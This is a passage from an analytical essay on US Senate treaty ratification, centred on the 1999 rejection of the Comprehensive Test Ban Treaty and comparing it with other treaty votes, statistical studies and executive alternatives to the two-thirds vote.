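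Kyl also raised safety. Only one of the nine weapon types had all six safety features the laboratories had invented, such as explosives that resist going off if the weapon is dropped or hit by a bullet. He said adding the missing features would require tests. The Arms Control Association replied that the whole arsenal met the modern standard against accidental nuclear explosions. Before the testing pause became long-term policy, the Pentagon considered 15 tests to make three warhead types safer, but decided the improvement was not worth the cost.

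### The laboratory directors' testimony

The directors of the three laboratories had supported the treaty in a February 1998 statement, but they sounded less sure when they testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Paul Robinson of the Sandia laboratory warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all tests while other countries conducted explosions too small to detect. Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought the stewardship programme would probably succeed but would not say that success was certain.

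Opponents quoted the testimony in the next day's debate, and the directors wrote a joint letter that day to clarify their position. They wrote that they could never guarantee that the weapons would stay reliable without tests, but were confident that a properly funded programme could maintain them. If the programme failed, Safeguard F would allow the president to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

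The letter had little effect on the argument. On 13 October Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, cited the directors as supporters of the treaty. Inhofe quoted Robinson and told colleagues that the directors did not support it. The testimony and the letter conflicted less than these speeches suggest, since on both days the directors had expressed confidence but given no guarantee. Senators disagreed about whether confidence was enough.

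The directors may have had other motives for their caution, although those who suspected this offered no direct evidence. The Arms Control Association suspected that the laboratories emphasised the programme's difficulties to protect their budgets. According to Deibel, some of the treaty's supporters wondered whether the directors had noticed that the treaty was losing and did not want to offend the Republican majority.

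Serving military leaders took a clearer position. General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the treaty, as did four of his predecessors. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked Shelton whether he was just following the president (Congressional Record (1999)). Shelton answered that these were his honest views, and that he could always retire if he did not want to state them.

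### Could another country cheat?

The treaty's monitoring network was supposed to detect explosions of one kiloton, or 1,000 tons of TNT, if the country testing made no effort to hide them. Kyl explained that a country could hide a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, such as a salt dome, which can weaken the shock that reaches distant instruments by a factor of up to 70. A one-kiloton test could then look like one of about 14 tons. He added that American tests of between 1 and 10 kilotons had generally been large enough to prove a new design.

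Supporters conceded that very small tests could escape detection but denied that they mattered. The Arms Control Association argued that tests below a few hundred tons could not properly show whether a modern hydrogen bomb worked. It also claimed that the treaty's monitoring network, American intelligence and civilian earthquake stations could together monitor explosions of one ton or less. If so, they would detect Kyl's muffled test. Kyl cited newspaper reports about the intelligence agencies and said the United States could not reliably detect such tests.

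Few senators could judge between these claims. Specter sat through five hours of secret briefings and concluded that the subject was complicated and came down to "a judgment call". John Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had told Republicans that the evidence was enough to justify voting no, but he later admitted to Specter that it would also justify voting yes.

Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, pointed out that the smallest tests would be just as hard to detect without a treaty. William Cohen, the secretary of defence, testified that the treaty would improve detection by adding several hundred monitoring sites around the world. These were good answers to the complaint that the treaty was unverifiable, but not to Robinson's worry. Unless the United States withdrew, the treaty would still have stopped it from responding to suspected cheating with tests of its own.

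Kyl also objected that the treaty did not define a nuclear explosion. John Holum, a State Department official, had acknowledged that the United States chose not to seek a definition because agreeing on a technical one would have been extremely difficult. The American government read the treaty as banning every nuclear explosion, however small, but Kyl feared that other governments would conduct tiny tests and call them legal.

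### A promise without an end date

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, first asked the Senate to postpone the vote. When that failed, he wrote to Helms on 13 October that he could not recommend a comprehensive ban "of unlimited duration". The treaty allowed a country to withdraw to protect its supreme interests, but Kissinger thought this right "more theoretical than practical", because presidents would be reluctant to leave an agreement with so many members.

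Inhofe said that no earlier president had proposed a ban that was both permanent and total. Specter cited a counterexample from 1958, when Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier that they stop testing "not just for two or three years, but indefinitely". But Eisenhower had made reliable inspection a condition of a ban, and opponents in 1999 did not believe the treaty provided it.

The senators also disagreed about what the United States would gain by permanently giving up nuclear tests. Kyl noted that India, Pakistan, China and France had all tested since the United States stopped in 1992. A government that wanted only a simple bomb, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, did not need to test. Supporters replied that a ban would make more advanced weapons harder to develop and would preserve the American lead. Specter asked how the United States could tell India and Pakistan not to test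 if it refused to ratify the treaty.

### Sixty-two senators ask for a delay

By 5 October senators from both parties had told Clinton over dinner at the White House that he would lose the vote. Two days later Richard Lugar of Indiana, the Republican who most often helped the administration on foreign policy, announced that he would vote no. His colleague Slade Gorton called Lugar's opposition "fatal". The treaty's supporters then tried to stop the vote.

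Warner and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, circulated a letter asking to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators signed it, including 24 Republicans (Bunn, *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*). Many of the Republicans opposed the treaty but wanted to avoid the damage that rejecting it outright might cause abroad. Clinton also formally requested a delay.

The signatures did not change the agreement of 1 October, because any senator could block a new agreement. The Republican leaders wanted Clinton to promise not to seek a vote before 2001, because they feared Democrats would revive the treaty just before the election. Clinton refused. He said that he would struggle to explain such a promise to allies and that events might make the treaty urgent. Specter suggested voting in mid-November 2000, after the election but before Clinton left office.

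Daschle offered a promise of his own, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances that he and Lott would define together. Gorton called the exception "absurd", although he too would have preferred to wait. Lott was close to an agreement with Daschle on the evening of 12 October when Kyl, Helms and other conservatives came to see him. Inhofe told Lott he would use his power as a senator to block any postponement.

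Some opponents also thought they had a legal reason not to wait. Douglas Feith, a Washington lawyer, pointed out to Kyl that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signing a treaty creates duties that last until the country makes clear it will not join. Kyl circulated this argument to colleagues on 12 October. Helms told the Senate that without an explicit rejection the treaty would be "effectively in force". Daschle replied that voting the treaty down would not end the obligation, because only the president could do that.

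The Senate could still have prevented the vote without unanimous consent. Lott had interrupted the debate to deal with a farm spending bill, and he needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. His motion would have failed on a tie if five Republicans had joined the 45 Democrats in opposing it, but all 55 Republicans voted for it, including the 24 who had signed the letter. According to Deibel, Warner said afterwards that senators should not have to challenge their own leader in this way. By signing the letter they had only advised Lott, but defeating his motion would have taken away his control of the Senate's schedule.

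The Senate rejected the treaty that evening. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, reported that it was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age. Forty-four Democrats voted for it, as did four Republicans: Specter, John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont and Gordon Smith of Oregon. Only Republicans voted against it.

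### Why popularity did not help

Between 70% and 80% of Americans supported the treaty in polls, and majorities favoured it in nearly every state. Newspapers had published more than 120 editorials in favour and fewer than 10 against. Democrats expected this support to frighten Republicans once a vote was near, and Biden hoped few senators would want to cast the deciding vote against the treaty.

The short schedule made that less likely. Clinton began a serious public campaign only in the first week of October, when most of the senators needed to block the treaty had already committed to voting against it. Because Kyl had collected many more votes than he needed, no single Republican had to take the blame for the defeat.

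Republicans also judged that most of the treaty's supporters did not care about it very much. Conservative activists, who helped fund and organise the party, strongly opposed it, and Lott had already angered them by voting for the chemical weapons treaty. The 2000 election suggests that the Republicans had judged the public correctly. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate, made the test ban the subject of his first television advertisement, but other issues decided the race.

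### Did the procedure defeat it, or the contents?

Clinton called the vote "partisanship at its worst". The Nation's *The Unthinkable* collected similar judgements from The Washington Post and The New York Times. The Arms Control Association's *An American Tragedy* blamed a small group of conservatives and a schedule that left no time to negotiate conditions.

Lott said that only the substance of the treaty had mattered. Spring (2011) agreed in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* and added that supporters had themselves insisted on immediate consideration. That last claim is partly right. Democrats had loudly demanded a vote, but the resolution they planned in September asked for hearings first and allowed six months.

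On the day of the vote, the two parties disagreed about whether the debate had been short. Daschle, a Democrat, argued that it had been, based on the number of days, while Helms, a Republican, disputed this based on the number of hours.

| Treaty | Days of Foreign Relations hearings (Daschle) | Days on the floor (Daschle) | Hours on the floor (Helms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
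| START I, 1992 | 19 | 5 | 9½ |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 1 | "A couple" | 22 scheduled |

The committee stage was unusually short, although the time on the floor was not. The Foreign Relations Committee, which Helms chaired, held a single day of hearings and produced no report. Helms replied that two other committees had held three hearings each. But his committee was responsible for the treaty, and he had kept it from examining the treaty for two years.

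The opposition of moderate Republicans is the best evidence that the treaty's contents mattered. Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* points out that Lugar and Olympia Snowe of Maine were hardly extremists. Lugar had long supported arms control, but he objected to the treaty itself as well as to the schedule. Kyl's count is also evidence against blaming the rushed debate. He had 34 votes against the treaty on 14 September, two weeks before Lott offered the vote, so it was already in danger of defeat.

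But those 34 senators had made up their minds without committee hearings, and many had heard mainly from Kyl's side. Lugar said many senators knew little about the treaty. John McCain said he had to vote no "at this time" and would have preferred to wait. Bunn, who regretted the result, thought only about a dozen Republicans were irreconcilably opposed to treaty limits on American weapons. If he was right, the others might have considered a treaty with stronger conditions.

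Deibel's explanation combines the two accounts. The ban was total and permanent, so careful senators wanted to be nearly certain about the stockpile and about detection before agreeing, but the hurried procedure left them too little time. This explanation fits Lugar and McCain better than either party's version. It also explains why the small doubts that the laboratory directors raised six days before the vote did so much damage.

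It is unclear whether more time would have saved the treaty. Even with all 45 Democrats, it needed 22 Republicans, and only four voted for it. Longer hearings could have reassured some of the 18 more Republicans it needed, but they would also have given Schlesinger and the former defence secretaries more opportunities to testify against it. Rushing the vote probably took away the treaty's best chance of winning those Republicans, though that chance may have been small.

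### The treaty and American testing since 1999

The United States did not resume nuclear testing after the defeat. Clinton kept the pause, and his secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told foreign governments that the United States would still act as a signatory should. Lott and Helms insisted that the vote had ended any obligation to do so, but they could not make the president say this. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee. Barack Obama's administration announced in 2011 that it would try to persuade senators to reconsider, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

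By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Its monitoring network is already operating and works better than the negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

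In late 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, explained why the order was confusing. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads, and it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not settle the matter.

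Experts interviewed by Losey (2025, *Experts*) warned that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Supporters of the treaty had made much the same argument in 1999. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

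In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian stations were inconclusive. Kyl had warned of this kind of uncertainty, and the case weakens the confident claims about detection that the Arms Control Association made at the time. The association now says that the network could miss very small tests, but that inspectors could help resolve such cases if the treaty were in force.

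The American government has meanwhile been looking for other ways to detect secret tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an experiment with ordinary explosives, intended to help scientists recognise the muffled nuclear tests that Kyl had described. A few days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites. As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing.

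## What best explains the different results?

Endorsement by people and institutions that senators trusted comes closest to explaining all four votes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 test ban, and the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals accepted the Montreal Protocol. Industry and unions opposed the climate treaty that diplomats were drafting in 1997, and the weapons laboratories gave the 1999 test ban only guarded support. But these groups based their positions partly on the burdens each treaty would impose, so endorsement was not a separate cause. Votes since 2010 also suggest that such endorsements persuade fewer Republicans than they once did.

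### Seven explanations against four votes

In the table, "yes" means that an observer who knew only that factor would have expected the result. For Byrd–Hagel, the result is that 95 senators warned against a climate treaty that lacked commitments from developing countries.

| Explanation | Test ban, 1963 (approved) | Montreal Protocol, 1988 (approved) | Byrd–Hagel, 1997 (warning) | Test ban, 1999 (rejected) |
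|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the science | Partly: fallout worried the public, but weapons experts disagreed | Yes: cancer estimates supported the cuts | No: believers and doubters voted alike | Partly: experts disagreed, as in 1963 |
| Cost and who bears it | Yes: underground tests continued | Yes: producers could afford the first cuts | Yes: industry and unions feared losing jobs | No: the United States had no tests planned |
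| Duties on rivals | Yes: the Soviet Union accepted the same ban | Partly: poorer countries got ten extra years | Yes: developing countries had no new duties | No: the ban was the same for everyone |
| Trusted endorsement | Yes: the Joint Chiefs, at a price | Yes: the administration and the producers | Yes: industry and unions were opposed | Partly: military leaders in favour, former defence secretaries against |
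| Permanence and the right to leave | No: this ban had no end date either | No visible role | No visible role | Yes: opponents objected to a permanent ban |
| Party control and polarisation | Yes: both parties had members on each side | Yes: a Republican president and a Democratic Senate agreed | No: both parties voted the same way | Yes: only Republicans voted against |
| Time and procedure | Yes: nearly three weeks of hearings | No: little debate, but no opposition | No: two hours of debate | Yes: one day of hearings in the responsible committee |

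The strength of the scientific evidence explains the different results least. Robert Byrd thought the climate evidence justified immediate action, yet he promised to help defeat a treaty that exempted China. Weapons scientists disagreed with one another in both 1963 and 1999, but the Senate approved the first test ban and rejected the second.

How much the United States would have had to give up can explain every vote except the last, because the test ban treaty the Senate voted on in 1999 would not have stopped any planned tests. Jon Kyl and other opponents did see a loss in giving up the option to test if old warheads developed faults. The size of that loss depended on how likely such faults were, which senators disagreed about.

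Whether a treaty imposed duties on rival countries best explains the Byrd–Hagel vote, but it doesn't explain the 1999 vote on the test ban treaty, because that treaty bound every member equally. Opponents of the test ban worried that other countries would cheat without being detected.

Neither test ban had an end date and both allowed withdrawal to protect supreme interests, so permanence alone cannot explain why the Senate approved the first and rejected the second. Permanence mattered more in 1999 because the second treaty also banned underground tests, which the first had allowed. A senator could more easily accept a permanent ban that let the weapons programme continue.

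The schedule helped the test ban's supporters in 1963 and probably hurt them in 1999. But a short schedule does little harm to a treaty that nobody opposes, as when the Senate quickly and quietly approved the Montreal Protocol.

### What four cases can establish

With seven explanations and only four votes, several combinations fit about equally well. Low cost plus a trusted endorser explains the three treaty votes, but so does low cost plus a Senate not yet divided along party lines. Polarisation, the end of the Cold War and the change in the Republican Party all came between the 1963 and 1999 votes, so comparing those two votes cannot separate their effects.

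Four cases can disprove a general rule. For example, most Americans supported the test ban treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999, so public support does not guarantee consent. Detailed records, such as those of James Schlesinger's half-hour meeting with Susan Collins, can also show how particular senators made up their minds.

But cases picked for their contrasting results cannot show how common each result is or how many votes each factor changed. One of the three treaties here failed, a far higher share than is usual in floor votes. The cases also influenced one another. Democrats modelled the 1999 safeguards on those of 1963, and Jesse Helms refused to hold hearings on the test ban until Bill Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol.

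### Four more votes

| Treaty | Date | Tally | Votes needed | Republicans for and against | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 25 September 1990 | 98–0 | 66 | None against | Renewed safeguards, including underground testing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29–26 | 28 conditions |
| New START | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13–26 | Terms on weapons modernisation, missile defence and short-range nuclear weapons |
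| Disability convention | 4 December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 8–38 | Reservations on states' powers and private conduct, in the defeated resolution |

The Senate took 16 years to approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. Only the treaty's verification terms changed in that time, which suggests that the ability to detect violations mattered. The vote is a weak test of the other explanations because nearly everything favoured approval. Testing could continue, the Soviet Union had the same limit, a Republican was president and the Cold War was ending.

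The Senate's 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention is more informative, because it came two years before the test ban vote. Clinton was president both times, Republicans held 55 seats, and Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The convention had no end date and opened American chemical companies to international inspection, but 29 Republicans still voted for it. The test ban's lack of an end date and Republican control of the Senate therefore cannot by themselves explain its defeat.

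Senators also accepted the convention without being sure that rivals would join. They struck out five of the 33 conditions in the resolution that came to the floor, including two that would have delayed American ratification until Russia and several hostile governments had joined. The treaty changed little for the armed forces, because Congress had already ordered them to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Trent Lott, the majority leader, voted yes after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other members used the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology. The Foreign Relations Committee had examined the convention far more thoroughly than it later examined the test ban.

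The disability convention is the strongest evidence that a treaty can fail in the Senate even when it would require little change from the United States. It required governments to protect the rights of disabled people, and the resolution of ratification declared that American law already met its obligations. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled by a war wound, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. The committee's chair, John Kerry, had expected it to pass easily.

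Opponents objected to international oversight in principle. Some home-schooling parents feared that the United Nations would interfere in how they taught their children. Groves (2021) argues in *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty, Which the Senate Must Oppose* that such conventions subject American law to international rules. Lawyers can draft reservations to answer this objection, but these will not satisfy a senator who rejects any outside review. No rival stood to gain from the treaty and Dole endorsed it, but too few of his fellow Republicans supported it.

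New START, a ten-year treaty with Russia, limited each country's deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The Senate voted on it in December 2010 and on the disability convention in December 2012, both times after an election but before the new Congress met. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), waiting until after the 2010 election gave a few moderate Republicans political cover to support New START. The same timing did not help the disability convention in 2012, when 36 Republicans had already signed a letter opposing any treaty vote in the post-election session.

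The number of Democratic seats also made a large difference. In December 2010, Democrats and their independent allies supplied 58 votes for New START, so it needed seven Republicans and got 13. Two years later they supplied 53 votes for the disability convention, so it needed 13 Republicans. It got eight, which would have been enough to approve New START.

### The price of Republican votes

Barack Obama's New START treaty replaced the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which George W. Bush signed in 2002. SORT limited deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550. The Senate approved SORT by 95 to 0 (Voteview's *108th Congress > Senate > Vote 43*), but 26 senators voted against New START.

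Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain the difference by how far senators trusted each president to judge whether the cuts were safe. In their model, a politician judges military spending by

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the benefit of being strong compared with the rival. A hawk puts more weight on strength and so has a higher g.

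The formula implies that each politician's ideal m is √(g × f) − f. Suppose the rival spends 10%. A hawk with a g of 0.9 wants to spend 20%, while a dove with a g of 0.4 wants to spend 10%. If the country currently spends 15%, the dove would like to cut spending even if the rival cheats on the treaty. Senators therefore cannot take a dovish president's signature as evidence that a treaty is safe.

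A hawkish senator with access to secret information can reassure colleagues. The president may have to secure this senator's endorsement with concessions, usually military spending that the treaty does not restrict. Colleagues who know about the concessions can still learn something from the endorsement, because the senator would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

Obama tried to win such an endorsement from Kyl, who had organised the opposition in 1999, by promising money to modernise nuclear weapons. He pledged $80 billion over ten years when he submitted New START in May 2010, and raised the total to about $85 billion in November. Officials contacted Kyl at least thirty times, but he still came out against the treaty. They then relied on Bob Corker of Tennessee, one of three Republicans who had supported it in committee, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Analysis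 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee passage of the New START* (2010). Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also endorsed the treaty.

Senators refused changes that would have needed Russia's agreement. They voted 59 to 37 against removing language in the preamble that linked offensive weapons to missile defence (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 282*), and 60 to 32 against adding a reference to shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia had a large advantage (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 283*). The Senate then addressed both concerns in the resolution of ratification, without requiring anything of Russia. It recorded its understanding that the treaty did not limit missile defences, apart from a ban on converting certain launchers, and told the president to seek talks on the shorter-range weapons.

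The theory also fits the two test bans. John F. Kennedy could offer the Joint Chiefs continued underground testing in return for their support, but Clinton's treaty banned the activity that hawks most wanted to protect. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, shows how the concessions needed to win votes can become too large. Sam Nunn, a Democratic defence specialist, wanted military spending to grow by at least 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and Jimmy Carter eventually offered about 4%. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

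The comparison between SORT and New START does not perfectly isolate the effect of party. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, between the two votes, and New START contained a new inspection system for senators to examine. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their model, a hawk votes the same way as a partisan who wants to deny the president a victory, so a vote against the treaty could come from either motive.

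Still, their list of treaties with Moscow shows a clear pattern. None of the nine agreements signed by Republican presidents drew more than six Senate votes against. Of the five that Democrats signed and the Senate voted on, four drew at least 15. One of those four was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Lyndon Johnson signed but the Senate approved by 83 to 15 in March 1969 (Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*), when Nixon was president. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is not on the list, breaks the pattern. The first President Bush's administration signed it, but 26 Republicans opposed it.

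### What the statistical studies found

Several studies have tested these explanations on more votes. James DeLaet and James Scott (2006) found that conservative senators were less likely to support arms control treaties from 1960 to 2001, and that partisanship grew more important over that period. David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman (2003) found that the Senate attached more reservations to treaties when it was more conservative overall, and when the senator with the deciding vote was more conservative. Their result fits the idea that the concessions required to win approval for a treaty depend on the senators whose votes are needed.

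*Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (Jeong 2020) examines whether public opinion influenced senators' votes on the test ban treaty in 1999 and New START in 2010. Jeong estimated each state's support for New START from census data and three national polls, which had 2,809 usable responses in total. Support ranged from about 57% in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80% in Hawaii and Connecticut. Senators from more supportive states were more likely to vote yes, with a coefficient of 1.49. After Jeong controlled for each senator's general ideology, the coefficient fell to 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

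Voters may therefore influence treaty votes mainly by electing liberal or conservative senators. This would explain why many Republicans could vote against New START even though most people in every state supported it. It also suggests that a publicity campaign just before a vote will change few senators' votes, though two treaties are a small sample.

Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, studied delay instead of votes. They collected 352 treaties among three or more countries and used survival models, which estimate the time until an event happens and can include treaties still waiting. They modelled the president's decision to submit a treaty separately from the Senate's decision to approve it.

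| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| President's party holds more seats in Congress (one standard deviation) | About 25% longer before the president submits the treaty |
| Year without a presidential election | Approval about 40% slower |
| Treaty needs implementing legislation | About 40% longer in the Senate |
| More conservative committee chair (one standard deviation) | Nearly 40% longer in the Senate |
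| Human rights treaty compared with an environmental one | More than 15 years longer in the Senate |

The first result is surprising because a president with more allies should win votes more easily. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that such a president would rather use the time to pass domestic laws. In a simpler comparison, presidents with a majority submitted about 16% of waiting treaties each year, compared with 20% for presidents without one. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the Senate stage, the share of seats held by the president's party had no clear effect on its own, but a larger share lengthened the delay from implementing legislation.

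The estimate that implementing legislation adds six years to the typical wait uses a human rights treaty under a Republican president as its baseline. Human rights treaties were the slowest group in the Senate, so the percentage estimates are a better guide for other subjects.

In 1999 the test ban treaty's supporters complained of too little debate, but these results show that for most treaties the problem of "time and procedure" is that leaders do not want to give up any floor time. Republican senator Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that this made leaders of both parties reluctant to force votes. For more than a decade, he said, treaties had needed support that "approaches unanimity" (in a speech excerpted in *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, an earlier draft of the study).

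Polarisation may also be older than the recent votes suggest. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Fordham and Flynn, 2022) traces Republican opposition to multilateral rules through a century of votes, starting with the Treaty of Versailles. Fordham and Flynn found that conservative Republicans kept this position during the Cold War, when they had little influence on foreign policy. Congressional leaders helped it survive by avoiding votes in which opposition would have had serious consequences. If they are right, there was less agreement behind the easy approvals before 1990 than the tallies imply, and conservatives' later control of the party explains more of the difference in results than any change in their views.

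### The treaties that never reached a vote

Recorded votes overstate how often treaties succeed, because presidents and Senate leaders usually hold back the ones they expect to lose. Of the 352 signed treaties that Kelley and Pevehouse studied, presidents submitted 320 to the Senate and the United States eventually ratified 268 (76%). Almost none of the other 84 lost a floor vote, so the success rate in recorded votes alone is close to 100%. Some of the 84 were probably too recent to have been ratified, but even 76% may be too high, since it leaves out agreements that American negotiators never signed because they expected opposition in the Senate.

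The Law of the Sea convention is the best-known example. Clinton submitted it in 1994, and presidents of both parties supported it. Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, blames its long delay on a small but determined opposition. When Obama's administration tried again in 2012, the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified, but the treaty did not even get a committee vote. This is further evidence that endorsements can fail to secure approval, though a list of floor votes would omit the case.

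Selection can also hide the reasons for failure. Suppose the Senate would reject every treaty that exempts a major rival. Presidents who knew this would not submit any, and the voting record would show no connection between exemptions and defeat. Clinton kept the Kyoto Protocol from the Senate for roughly this reason. Treaties with weak terms that do reach the floor probably have an unusual advantage, such as a popular president or powerful sponsor, which can make the terms look less important than they are.

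Kelley and Pevehouse checked for this kind of distortion. They estimated how long each treaty would wait before the president sent it to the Senate, and added the estimate to their model of the Senate. It had no significant effect, which gives some reassurance about their own results. But the check could cover only treaties that presidents had signed and intended to send to the Senate.

The problem has grown as presidents have submitted fewer treaties. The Senate approved an average of just over 15 a year between 1930 and 1999, according to Just Security. George W. Bush submitted well over 100 in eight years, while Donald Trump had submitted one by the start of his third year in office. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) noted in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* that Obama used far fewer treaties than earlier presidents, although his party controlled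 the Senate. He made other kinds of international agreement at about the usual rate. In a later book, Peake blames extreme polarisation for presidents' turn away from treaties, according to Clemson University, where he teaches.

Treaties defeated on the floor are unusual too, because someone had to schedule the vote. The 1999 vote took place only after Democrats misjudged the opposition, and Kerry brought forward the disability convention in 2012 because he thought it was among the easier treaties to pass.

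## Can a president avoid the two-thirds vote?

A president can usually avoid the two-thirds vote. One who expects to lose it can ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by ordinary legislation, make it on presidential authority alone, or settle for a promise with no legal force. In its first 50 years under the Constitution, the United States concluded 60 treaties with the Senate's consent and 27 binding agreements without it. Between 1939 and 1989 it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 other binding agreements, so only about 6% were treaties made under Article II, and the share has fallen since. These figures come from a draft of the American Law Institute's guide to foreign relations law, on the institute's website, The ALI Adviser.

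A binding agreement has the same status under international law whichever route the president takes, but the route affects who has to approve it in the United States and what legal effect it can have there.

| Route | Votes needed | Legal basis | Force inside the United States | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | The Treaty Clause | Some treaties become law directly, others need a statute | The president withdraws, though some lawyers dispute this power |
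| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate; none if an existing statute authorises it | An act of Congress | Whatever the statute provides | The president usually withdraws, but the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | None | The president's own constitutional powers | Little, except when it settles claims against foreign governments | The president withdraws |
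| Non-binding arrangement | None | The president's power to conduct diplomacy | None of its own, though agencies can act under existing laws | Usually at once, with no legal penalty |

### Approval by both houses

Congress can authorise an agreement before the talks, approve it afterwards, or do both, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains. As early as 1792, Congress authorised the Postmaster General to arrange mail deliveries with foreign postmasters.

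Congress can approve a finished agreement with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. But opponents can usually require 60 votes to end Senate debate on a bill, as they can on a treaty. In a full Senate, this route therefore lowers the number of votes needed from 67 to 60, but it also requires the House's approval, which a treaty does not. The disability convention, which received 61 votes in 2012, could have passed the Senate as a bill, but it would also have needed approval from a Republican-controlled House. The test ban treaty, which received 48 votes in 1999, would have failed as a bill too.

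Trade agreements have mostly avoided the 60-vote problem. Under a procedure called trade promotion authority, or fast-track, Congress sets goals for the talks in advance, and both houses agree to vote on the result without amendments or a filibuster (the use of long debate to block a bill). Congress approved 16 comprehensive free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, all but one under fast-track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). The latest authority expired in July 2021, and Congress had not renewed it by September 2025.

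If Congress has authorised an agreement in advance, the president can make it without another vote. Some laws that give this authorisation are narrow. The CLOUD Act, for example, allows data-sharing agreements only with countries that protect privacy and civil liberties well. Others leave nearly everything to the president. The ALI Adviser cites a study in which 88.3% of the agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, and 5.5% on the president's authority alone. But officials sometimes cite laws that do not mention international agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the State Department generally does not explain how it interprets such laws.

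A bill approving an agreement can also give agencies new powers and impose new duties on companies, so supporters may not need a separate vote on implementing legislation. If officials rely on an existing statute instead, they can require only what it allows.

### Agreements without a vote

Since the early years of the republic, presidents have made some binding agreements on their own, known as sole executive agreements. In 1813, during a war with Britain, James Madison agreed with the British on how to treat and exchange prisoners. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements connected with recognising foreign governments and settling claims against them, and many lawyers accept that the president, as commander in chief, can also make some military agreements. The State Department has recently cited the president's own powers as the basis for a security agreement with Ukraine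 and for agreements on American troops in Ecuador and Paraguay.

The courts have not clearly defined the limits of this power. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, reasoning that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. The case is a weak precedent because the government had also failed to follow a procedure Congress had set for restricting food imports. Still, a president acting alone generally cannot create new duties for companies or spend money that Congress has not provided.

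A non-binding arrangement avoids most of these legal questions. The State Department has relied on the president's authority to represent the country in foreign affairs for every such arrangement it has reported since late 2023. These arrangements include a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a political understanding among several countries on the responsible military use of AI.

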